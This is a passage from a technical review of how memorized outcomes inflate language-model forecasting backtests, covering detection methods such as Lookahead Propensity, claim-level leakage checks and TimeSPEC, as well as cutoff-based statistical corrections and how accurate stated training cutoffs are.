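B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

C = B / (B + 1)

If p is above 1/e (about 0.37), B is set to 1, so C is 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination. A p-value of 0.05 gives C = 0.71, and 0.001 gives 0.98. When the researchers trained two models on reworded versions of half of a test, C was close to 1 on that half and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the other half.

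They present C as a measure of both how likely contamination is and how severe it is. It is more defensible as a measure of likelihood. B is the most that a given p-value can favor contamination, and the conversion to C assumes even odds beforehand, so C is a ceiling on the probability of contamination. C is less suited to measuring severity because it also rises with the number of questions, so a small leak in a large test can score close to 1.

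The method works best on problems whose numbers can be changed without changing the difficulty. It would be hard to apply to a backtest, because a question about a past election, for example, has no altered copy that is equally difficult and has a known outcome.

### Lookahead Propensity

Gao and colleagues take a more direct route and ask the model for the outcome, giving it nothing to reason from. Their prompt contains a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The model has to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown" if it does not recall. Lookahead Propensity (LAP) is the probability it gives to the two definite answers:

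LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on July 29, 2020. Average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when news coverage of markets was heavy. In 2024, after the cutoff, none of 7,806 queries produced a value above 0.0001.

LAP measures whether the model commits to an answer, right or wrong, so Gao and colleagues checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicted actual returns. An increase of 1 in this difference was associated with a return 0.26 percentage points higher, and the relationship came entirely from the half of the data with higher LAP. This is evidence of real memory, but the relationship is weak. Many of the confident answers were probably guesses, because daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points and reliable recall of their direction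 would have produced a much larger figure.

A model may also remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for this, the researchers assume that

forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, L is the strength of the model's memory, and γ is the extent to which memory enters its forecasts. If the honest forecast is the best possible one, this is Zhang and Stadie's formula with w = γ × L. The tester uses LAP for L but cannot observe γ, so the test relies on a regression:

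outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast) + error

If memory enters the forecasts, they should predict outcomes better when LAP is high, so β₃ should be positive. Otherwise, they should be equally informative whether LAP is high or low, and β₃ should be zero. The decision rule is a one-sided significance test on β₃, which can show that γ is above zero but not how large it is.

Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1, a highly significant difference (t = 3.64). A second test, in which the model predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of earnings calls, gave a weaker result in the same direction (t = 2.01). On data from after the cutoff,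 β₃ was not significant in either test.

That last result is weak evidence because LAP hardly varied after the cutoff, which left the regression almost no chance of finding an effect. News coverage could also explain the positive β₃, because LAP is highest when coverage is heavy, and prices may also react more strongly to headlines then. In 2024, when the model could not have remembered the outcomes, each one-step increase in the rating was associated with a return 0.44 points higher, a larger difference than at full LAP in the earlier data. The link between headlines and returns therefore changes for reasons other than memory. The test is easy to run and can warn of memorization, but after a positive result, researchers need to check whether the high-LAP cases differ in some other way.

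### Filtering single forecasts

The LAP regression gives one result for a whole set of forecasts, so it doesn't identify which ones to drop from a backtest. In March 2026, Roy and colleagues reported that using membership scores to filter out contaminated forecasts greatly improved the returns of a simulated stock portfolio. They have since withdrawn that result. Among other errors, they had deducted trading costs from the comparison strategies' returns but not from their own strategy's.

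Their corrected study is useful evidence that such scores fail on single forecasts. It covers seven open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and 42,800 short prompts about stocks on particular dates. The study counted a prompt as seen by a model if its date fell before that model's cutoff. One score separated seen from unseen prompts perfectly, but only because it combined five membership measures with the time between the date and the cutoff, which defined the two groups. Without that time, the membership measures reached an AUROC of 0.87.

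Even this figure is weak evidence of memory. Roy and colleagues held the date fixed and tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. The raw scores seemed to do this well, with averages between 0.64 and 0.99 for the five measures. But some models give almost any text a higher probability than others do, and here those models tended to have later cutoffs. When the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the averages fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, about chance, which indicates that the raw scores had been distinguishing between models rather than between seen and unseen prompts.

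TinyLlama appeared to be an exception, with an AUROC of 0.93 across its own prompts, but a gradual change in the scores over time explains its results better than memory does. If the model's memory were responsible, the difference should have remained clear between prompts from just before and just after the cutoff, which are otherwise most alike. The AUROC instead fell to 0.79 for prompts within twelve months of the cutoff, 0.43 for those within six and 0.38 for those within three.

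The portfolio results are consistent with this. For each stock and date, the filter kept only the forecasts from models with lower contamination scores. The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.37, compared with 0.22 for all seven models together. One significance test supported the improvement, but another did not. Leaving out the weakest model for every stock and date, instead of filtering, gave 0.38. Returns are a crude test of detection, though, because dropping a remembered forecast often means dropping a correct one.

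These results do not rule out every detector. The models were small, and a date before the cutoff shows only that a model could have seen the outcome. The prompts were templates, such as the start of a sentence giving a share's closing price, and did not include the outcome. The five measures did not include LAP, which involves prompting the model for the outcome.

### Checking a forecast claim by claim

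In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) look for leakage in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Their method requires only the written rationale and the date the forecast is supposed to be from. Another model splits the rationale into single factual claims and sorts them by type. The method treats definitions and lasting facts as safe, and claims that state the outcome or its consequences as leaked. For the rest, the system estimates when each fact first became public, searching the web if the date the model gave looks doubtful. A claim counts as leaked if the fact became public after the forecast date.

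A late claim matters more if it strongly influenced the prediction. To measure this influence, the researchers have the model predict again from different subsets of the claims. Each claim's weight is its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that claim is added, across every possible order of adding the claims.

Suppose a model gives 50% with no claims, 60% with claim A alone, 80% with claim B alone and 84% with both. Claim A adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its weight is 7. Claim B adds 30 or 24, so its weight is 27. If only B is leaked, the leakage rate is 27 / 34, or 79%:

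leakage rate = total weight of leaked claims / total weight of all claims

A claim's weight counts as positive even if the claim lowered the prediction. A set of n claims has 2ⁿ subsets, so for long rationales the researchers estimate the weights from a sample.

One test question was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, to be answered as of September 1, 2018. Qwen3.5-35B gave a rationale with seven claims. Three described events in August, so they contained no information from after that date. Three referred to a settlement with the US securities regulator, which the model dated to late August, though it came on September 29. The last claim, which had the largest weight, mentioned a $20 million fine and so revealed the answer. The leakage rate was 46%.

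The researchers also built a system, TimeSPEC, that uses these checks to produce forecasts that rely less on later information. The model first searches the web for material from before the forecast date and writes a forecast with reasons. The system removes claims that use information from after that date. The model then searches again and writes a new rationale, which goes through the same check. Finally, the system makes a forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

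Zhang and colleagues compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models tested. Each cell shows the leakage rate, followed by the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
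| Instruction and web search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Compared with web search alone, TimeSPEC cut the leakage rate by more than 80% for every model. Accuracy fell slightly, with the Brier score rising by 0.015 for Qwen and by 0.004 or less for the other two models. On 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, where the models could not have remembered the outcomes, forecasts with web search still had leakage rates of 17% to 19% because late information got through the search engine's date filter.

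The loss in performance depended heavily on the task. In three further tests, Qwen ranked five stocks by their returns between December 2019 and June 2020, estimated basketball players' salaries, and predicted US Supreme Court decisions. Performance is on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the leakage rate is in parentheses.

| Task | Instruction only | Instruction and web search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
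| Stock ranking | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| Court decisions | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Zhang and colleagues treat the drop in performance from web search to TimeSPEC as the amount that leakage had contributed. This is plausible for the stocks, since nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen how the pandemic would move them. On the other tasks, some of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence. As a precaution, TimeSPEC treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it came from the last day of that year, so it can reject facts that were already public.

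Checking the claims in a rationale can also miss leakage. When the model ranked five healthcare stocks, its first rationale cited Moderna's vaccine work in early 2020, and the ranking was perfect. After self-review removed the most obvious late claims, the new ranking still had Moderna first and only swapped the bottom two stocks. TimeSPEC checks claims more thoroughly, but it can't detect whether a model chose true, early facts because it remembered the outcome. The leakage rates in the tables are also low partly because TimeSPEC filters claims with much the same checks that the researchers then used to grade it.

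### Exposure and influence

Knowing that a model has seen an answer doesn't show how much the answer changed its forecast. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, showed this with several older models, including GPT-4o. They asked for the past share prices of seven large technology companies, and GPT-4o recalled about 79% of them. They then told it to imagine the date was a year earlier and predict the same prices. A prediction counted as leaked if the model had recalled the price when asked directly and the prediction was within 3% of that price. The leakage rate was 87% with a plain request, but 5% when the prompt told the model to reason step by step from the price on the earlier date.

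The model had the same memories in both cases, so a detector that measured exposure would have given the same result for both. In Zhang and Stadie's formula, exposure only allows w to be above zero. If the model ignores what it remembers, w is zero and the score does not change. Estimating w requires comparing the model's forecast with the one it would have made without the memory.

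## Measuring how much memory inflates a score

No outsider can directly compare a released model with a copy trained without the later text, because nobody can remove that text from the model's training. A substitute trained only on older text would need a cutoff before every question in the backtest, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the original. Testers therefore usually compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff.

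### Scores before and after the cutoff

If a model does much better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on later ones, researchers usually conclude that it remembered some of the earlier answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, made this comparison with questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. All 11 models with questions on both sides of their cutoffs were more accurate on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the earlier questions and 44% of the later ones.

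The study also compared ten large commercial models with five small ones. When Douven averaged the forecasts within each group, the small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse on the main set of questions, but only 8.9% worse on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Douven attributes the difference between these two gaps to contamination.

Recency could produce the same pattern. If a model's training text ends in December 2025, the text may cover the candidates and polls for an election in January 2026 but not even name the candidates for one in July. The model will probably do worse on the July election, although neither outcome was in its training text. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from medical cases, reports that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set. It names both contamination and outdated medical knowledge as causes,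 but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Zhang and Stadie ran the check on questions whose answers the models should not have been able to memorize. They scored each of five flagship models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after that model's stated training cutoff, and split those questions into an earlier and a later half. They measured how far the model's squared error fell below that of a human crowd's forecast. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. By the usual check, four of the five models would therefore appear to remember outcomes that came after their training data ended.

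The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, no gap exceeded 0.017 and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gap seems to grow with the length of the period the questions cover, as it should if the models' knowledge gradually becomes outdated.

Zhang and Stadie also take this result as support for the stated cutoffs, but it is less convincing evidence for that. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it could not have remembered anything from March 2026, whatever its real cutoff was. If its training data ran a few months past the stated date, memory could still explain part of its original gap.

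### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores cannot determine how much memory has inflated them, however many questions it contains. They write the model's average squared error as m(x, g), where x is the difficulty of a question and g is the time from the cutoff to the question's resolution, negative if it resolved before the cutoff. This observed error has two parts:

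m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

The honest error m₀ is the error the model would have if it used only legitimate information, and L is the amount by which memory reduces that error. L is zero or more for questions from before the cutoff and zero for those after it, because a model cannot remember an outcome from after its training data end. The inflation B is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff. The proof allows m₀ to change over time in any way, since nobody knows how a question's recency affects it.

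After the cutoff, m₀ equals m, so the tester can observe it. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only the difference between m₀ and L. Any honest error from m up to 1, the largest possible squared error, fits the same data. The inflation can therefore be anywhere in this range:

0 ≤ B ≤ average of (1 − m) over questions from before the cutoff

Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. B can then be anything from 0 to 0.85:

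| Honest error before the cutoff | Inflation B | Explanation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | Recency accounts for the whole gap |
| 0.18 | 0.03 | Recency and memory both contribute |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Memory accounts for the whole gap |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | The earlier questions were harder, and memory more than made up for it |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | Every honest forecast was certain and wrong |

All five rows produce the same observed scores, so adding questions would make the 0.15 and the 0.20 more precise but would not show which row is correct. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of memorized answers. If the earlier questions were harder, memory could exactly offset the added difficulty.

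The last row is absurd. Capping the honest error at 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, would narrow the range to between 0 and 0.10, but real models can do worse than 0.25. On Douven's main set of questions, all 15 models scored between 0.27 and 0.41, even with whatever help memory gave them.

Narrowing the range safely requires information beyond the scores. Zhang and Stadie consider three sources: the exact cutoff date, a second model, and reworded questions.

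### A jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity is a method from economics that looks for a sudden change at a known threshold. A model should know almost as much about the week after its cutoff as about the week before, so recency should change its error only gradually. Memory of outcomes, by contrast, stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error there is therefore a sign of memory:

J = error just after the cutoff − error just before it

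If trend lines fitted to the two sides reach 0.17 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after it, J is 0.03. This is how much memory reduced the average error on questions that resolved just before the cutoff.

The method assumes that nothing else, such as the mix of questions, changes abruptly on the cutoff date. Testers can check this by looking for jumps at dates with no cutoff. They can also vary the length of the period they compare, and move the assumed cutoff by a month or so, since developers state cutoffs only approximately.

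*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's Brier score jumped by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Because the jumps came at different dates, a general change in the questions cannot explain both. Human forecasters found questions from before and after the cutoff about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, while the models averaged 0.11 before it and 0.24 after. Recency may explain some of the difference in the models' averages, but it is unlikely to cause a sharp break.

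A jump at the cutoff can understate the effect of memory for two reasons. Text about the last weeks before the cutoff has had little time to enter the training data, so the model may remember those outcomes less well than older ones. Also, some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are nearly settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls, so a model can answer them well without remembering the outcome.

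A jump can also overstate the effect of memory. In the experiment with planted answers, the twin that had learned the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, but memory had lowered its error by only 0.024 per question on average. Its bias toward "no" widened the jump by worsening its forecasts on later questions. The other twin, which had learned no outcomes, showed a jump of 0.012, within the noise. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat J as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff.

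Even an accurate estimate of the jump applies only to questions near the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, the tester has to estimate what the error on earlier questions would have been without memorized answers. This means extending the error curve backward from questions after the cutoff, which requires assuming the curve's shape. Zhang and Stadie tried this with one version of GPT-4o on programming problems. Depending on the curve and the period they fitted, the correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, so they did not use it.

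### A clean model for comparison

Difference-in-differences, another method from economics, can estimate the inflation over the whole backtest. It needs a second model, the control, that could not have seen any of the answers, usually because its cutoff comes before all the questions. The control's error may also change from the earlier questions to the later ones, but memory cannot be the reason. Subtracting that change from the target model's change leaves the inflation:

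B = target's change in error − control's change in error

Suppose the target's Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.20 between the earlier and later questions, and the control's rises from 0.22 to 0.25. Then B is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, and the target's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The control can have a worse score overall because B depends only on the changes. The tester also has to weight the questions so that both periods have the same mix.

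This comparison assumes that, without memory, both models' errors would have changed by the same amount between the earlier and later questions. That is a strong assumption, because a control with an earlier cutoff is further from the events and may lose its advantage at a different rate. The tester cannot check it on the earlier questions, where the target may be using memory, but can check whether the two models' errors move in parallel on questions neither could have seen, and whether different controls give similar results.

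A weak or very old control model makes the estimate too high. It has little information about either period, so its error hardly changes between them and there is little to subtract. The estimate then includes the benefit of the target's more recent information as if it were memory.

Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this problem with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target. They chose GPT-5 as the control in advance because, of two candidates, its forecasts behaved more like Qwen3.5's on clean questions. The estimated inflation was +0.020 with GPT-5 and rose to +0.055 when they replaced it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose cutoff is September 2021. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, so the example is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

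The opposite mismatch hides memory. If the control's knowledge goes stale faster than the target's, the subtraction removes too much.

### Paraphrase probes

A tester without a suitable cutoff or control can ask each question in several wordings and average the forecasts to reduce the effect of any one wording. The tester then checks for a positive covariance between forecast and error, which partial memory produces in a calibrated model. If the model is overconfident, the tester first has to recalibrate its forecasts using questions the model could not have seen.

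The covariance can reveal memory but does not measure how much memory inflates the score. It is the same at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, although memory reduces the Brier score by 36% of the maximum at w = 0.2 and 96% at w = 0.8. Even a model that remembers every outcome perfectly passes the test.

Zhang and Stadie tried the method on Qwen3.5 with 560 questions, each worded eight ways. They had decided in advance to trust the result only if it held under two ways of recalibrating the forecasts. With Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, the covariance was 0.0100 higher on questions the model might remember than on clean ones, a significant difference. With isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps, the difference was 0.0058 and not significant. The method failed their check, and they recommend it only as a warning sign.

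### Results for recent models

Zhang and Stadie's main audit covers models with cutoffs in 2025. They measured the lead of each of four flagship models over two comparison models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the 90 days before and after a given date. If a flagship has memorized outcomes, its lead should drop at its own cutoff and not at the other dates. Positive numbers in the table are drops in the lead, and bold marks each model's own cutoff.

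| Model | March 2025 | April 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | **−0.009** | +0.015 | −0.065 | +0.018 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.034 | **+0.022** | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.012 | +0.022 | **−0.051** | +0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.008 | +0.010 | −0.011 | **+0.034** |

No model had a significant drop at its own cutoff. The only significant value in the table, −0.065 for DeepSeek-V3.1, has the opposite sign to the one expected from memorization and is for a date other than that model's cutoff.

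The comparison models could also have learned these outcomes, because their cutoffs are in January 2026. This matters little at the earlier dates, where memory could help them on questions from both before and after the date. Around December 2025, though, it could help them on all the questions before the date but only some of those after it. Their scores could then drop too, which would hide part of any drop for GPT-5.5.

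Zhang and Stadie could make a cleaner comparison for GPT-5.5, because ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the events resolved. Those forecasts cannot contain any memory of the outcomes. GPT-5.5's lead over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The drop was 0.087 when they compared 60 days on each side of the cutoff and 0.061 when they compared 120. A gradual decline in GPT-5.5's lead probably doesn't explain the drop, because it would have to be many times faster than the decline they measured after the cutoff.

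The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff is the audit's best evidence of memory in a recent flagship, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. Some of these were significant, so the method seems to give false positives more often than its confidence intervals imply, but all were smaller than GPT-5.5's jump. A similar comparison for GPT-5.4 showed a drop of 0.037, which was not significant.

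The audit also used GPT-5 as a matched control for five models, including Qwen3.5, and compared questions from before and after July 2025. The models' own gaps ranged from +0.006 to +0.060, though only MiniMax-M3's was significant. After GPT-5's change was subtracted, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. Two were significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5's change was too large a correction for those models. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may remember outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If memory helped it equally in both periods, the test would not detect the effect.

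Zhang and Stadie tested the approach on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated programming-contest problems where earlier work had documented contamination. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff, both relative to models whose cutoffs fall after all the problems. Neither model showed a significant change at the other dates tested. When Zhang and Stadie accounted for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's result held, but Claude's became marginal.

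They then tested four newer models on the same problems, and none gave a clear positive result. GPT-5's estimate was significantly negative, at −11.9 points, because the control models did better relative to GPT-5 on later problems for reasons unrelated to memory. That mismatch was larger than either of the two positive results. A mismatch of the same size in the other direction would have looked like strong contamination.

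### What a null result can exclude

Most of these tests gave no significant result, which can mean that memory had little effect or that the test was too imprecise to detect it. Zhang and Stadie therefore report a minimum detectable effect for each test, equal to 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. A true effect of that size would give a significant result 80% of the time.

For the four flagships in the table, the minimum detectable effect ranged from 0.053 for GPT-5.5 to 0.111 for Kimi-K2.6. For the five models with GPT-5 as a control, it ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. Kimi-K2.6's 0.111 implies a standard error of about 0.04, so for that model the test would detect a true jump of 0.05 only about one time in four.

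If the comparison is valid, the confidence interval shows which effect sizes a result rules out. In the table, GPT-5.5's estimate of +0.034 has an interval from −0.007 to +0.070, which is compatible with no effect from memory or a sizable one, but not with an effect of 0.10.

Sixteen planted documents per question lowered the twin's Brier score by about 0.04, and none of the nine tests could reliably detect an average effect of that size. On Douven's main set of questions, the four best models scored within 0.02 of one another, so memorization too slight for these tests to detect could change their ranking.

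### Tests that find no drop after the cutoff

Some studies find no drop in accuracy on questions from after a model's training cutoff, and treat this as a sign that memory did not affect the results. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions about professional rules and procedures, drawn from sources such as regulators and licensing boards. Fourteen of the models did as well or better on questions whose sources appeared after the model's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.5% of these correctly, compared with 59.6% of the earlier ones.

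The samples are very small for the newest models. GPT-5.4's 77.8% after the cutoff comes from three questions, each asked three times. Krishnan and colleagues could date the sources of only 219 questions, and for 133 of those they assigned a date based on the website. The cutoffs are also uncertain. Krishnan and colleagues put GPT-5.4's at June 2025, whereas Zhang and Stadie used August 2025 and Douven used September 2024.

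The dates are also those of the documents, and the facts in them may be older. A safety limit in a 2025 document may have been in force for decades, and a model could have learned it from many older texts. Krishnan and colleagues had also removed every question that three of the smaller models all answered correctly, which may have removed more of the older, widely known material and left harder questions on the earlier side. Zhang and Stadie's proof shows that even a large, well-dated sample with no drop would not rule out memory.

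*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, also reports no consistent advantage on tasks from before the cutoff once it groups them by difficulty. But it covers only 40 tasks and could easily miss a substantial drop. On the easy tasks, an agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on those from before the cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it, with a margin of 21.4 on the later score.

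Whether accuracy drops after the cutoff can also depend on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Across eight models, accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff. They then blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection and had three of the models fill them in. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, it was 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for three other models.

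Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. With multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, the change after the cutoff was:

| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
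| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

To investigate the cause, the researchers took 40 papers from the published training data of the model OLMo 2. They estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones, even though the model had trained on the paper in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that contamination may be present even without a drop.

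If a model cannot use what it remembers when the wording changes, however, scores on the rewritten test need less correction for inflation. In the formula for partial memory, rewriting lowers w, though probably by less for widely reported events. GPT-4o mini's results on the Wikipedia questions fit this, since about two thirds of its drop remained after rewriting.

### From a corrected score to a calibration curve

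Even a successful correction gives only an adjusted average score, which is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose half of the events in a test happen and a model's adjusted Brier score is 0.25. The model may have answered 50% every time, which gives an ECE of zero, or it may have claimed certainty every time and been right on three quarters of the questions, which gives an ECE of 0.25.

A calibration curve groups forecasts by stated probability, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does for prediction markets, and memory changes which group a forecast falls into. In the earlier example, memory moved some of the 30% forecasts to 65% and the rest to 15%. Subtracting a control model's results group by group would not correct for this, because the target model's 65% group contains different questions than it would have without memory.

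Some of Douven's results may show this kind of movement. Two Gemini models gave significantly more extreme probabilities on questions from before their cutoffs. More recent knowledge could also contribute, since it gives a model reason to be more confident.

The subtraction could correct a simpler measure of calibration, average confidence minus accuracy across all questions. It would require a control whose overconfidence changes over time as the target's would without memorized answers. The result would show whether the target was overconfident overall, but not at which probabilities.

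To correct the whole curve, a tester would need the honest forecast for each question. Rearranging the formula for partial memory gives

honest forecast = (forecast − w × outcome) / (1 − w)

If a model gave 65% to an event that happened, the honest forecast was 42% if w was 0.4, 30% if w was 0.5, and 13% if w was 0.6. Small errors in w therefore move a forecast to a different part of the calibration curve, and at w = 1 the honest forecast cannot be recovered. A single average w would not be good enough, because w varied widely with question difficulty in the experiment with planted answers.

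TimeSPEC, the claim-checking system that Zhang and colleagues built, produces a new forecast for each question with the late information filtered out. But a calibration curve drawn from these forecasts would describe the model combined with its search and filtering, rather than the probabilities the model gives on its own. The remaining option is to use only questions the model could not have seen, which requires knowing when its training data actually end.

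## Stated cutoffs, self-reports and instructions to forget

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, so the simplest way to find questions a model could not have seen is to use only questions from after that date. Testers who need older questions can ask the model whether it knows an answer, tell it to ignore everything after a certain date, or remove names and dates that might trigger a memorized answer. They can also train a new model on old text alone, but this costs more.

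### What a stated cutoff means

Developers state a cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. A backtest needs a guarantee that the model has no later information, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff does not provide one. The date may describe only the text from the first and largest stage of training, and the human ratings that developers collect for post-training can introduce later facts. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff.

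Facts from after the cutoff can also reach a model after training through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. The system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to elicit later knowledge from a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt that gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. The meeting was not announced until November 8. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the model was trained on later data, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could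 have guessed the most likely date. But the example shows that a model may deny knowledge under one prompt and answer correctly under another.

The release date is a safer limit because a model cannot have trained on events that happened after its developer finished it. Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper bound, apart from later changes to the system prompt. This assumes that the developer does not quietly update the model under the same name, which outsiders can check only if the model's weights are downloadable.

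Using the release date means discarding the clean questions between the real cutoff and the release. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise, but note that developers now release models so soon after their cutoffs that the two rules may give the same date. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of forecasting tests that starts on March 1, 2026, uses the release date for five of its twelve models because their developers give no cutoff. Another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a stated cutoff of February 16, less than two weeks before the first questions.

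### Measuring where knowledge ends

A tester who doubts a stated cutoff can estimate the date from the model's answers. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news stories from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn some of them into questions. From about 8,400 candidates, they selected 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict before the news broke, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. A model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. An algorithm then searched for dates when a tested model's average grade changed abruptly, without assuming how many such dates there were.

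| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
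| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |

For 20 of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, the last drop came in or before the stated month. It came one month late for Grok 3, two months late for Grok 4 and seven months late for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the drop is late, the model may remember answers to questions the tester considers clean. An early drop doesn't harm a backtest, although the tester may discard some questions unnecessarily.

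Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops may have learned from different periods at different stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. But thirteen models from nine developers had a drop in February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training at once, so the questions may get harder at that point, or the web text that all the companies use may become scarcer.

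The measured date may also be when a model stops answering rather than when its knowledge ends. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they did not know, and after their last drops GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. Pęzik and colleagues warn that post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff even if its training data covered them. GPT-4o's answer about Biden and Xi suggests that a different prompt might get a model to answer such questions.

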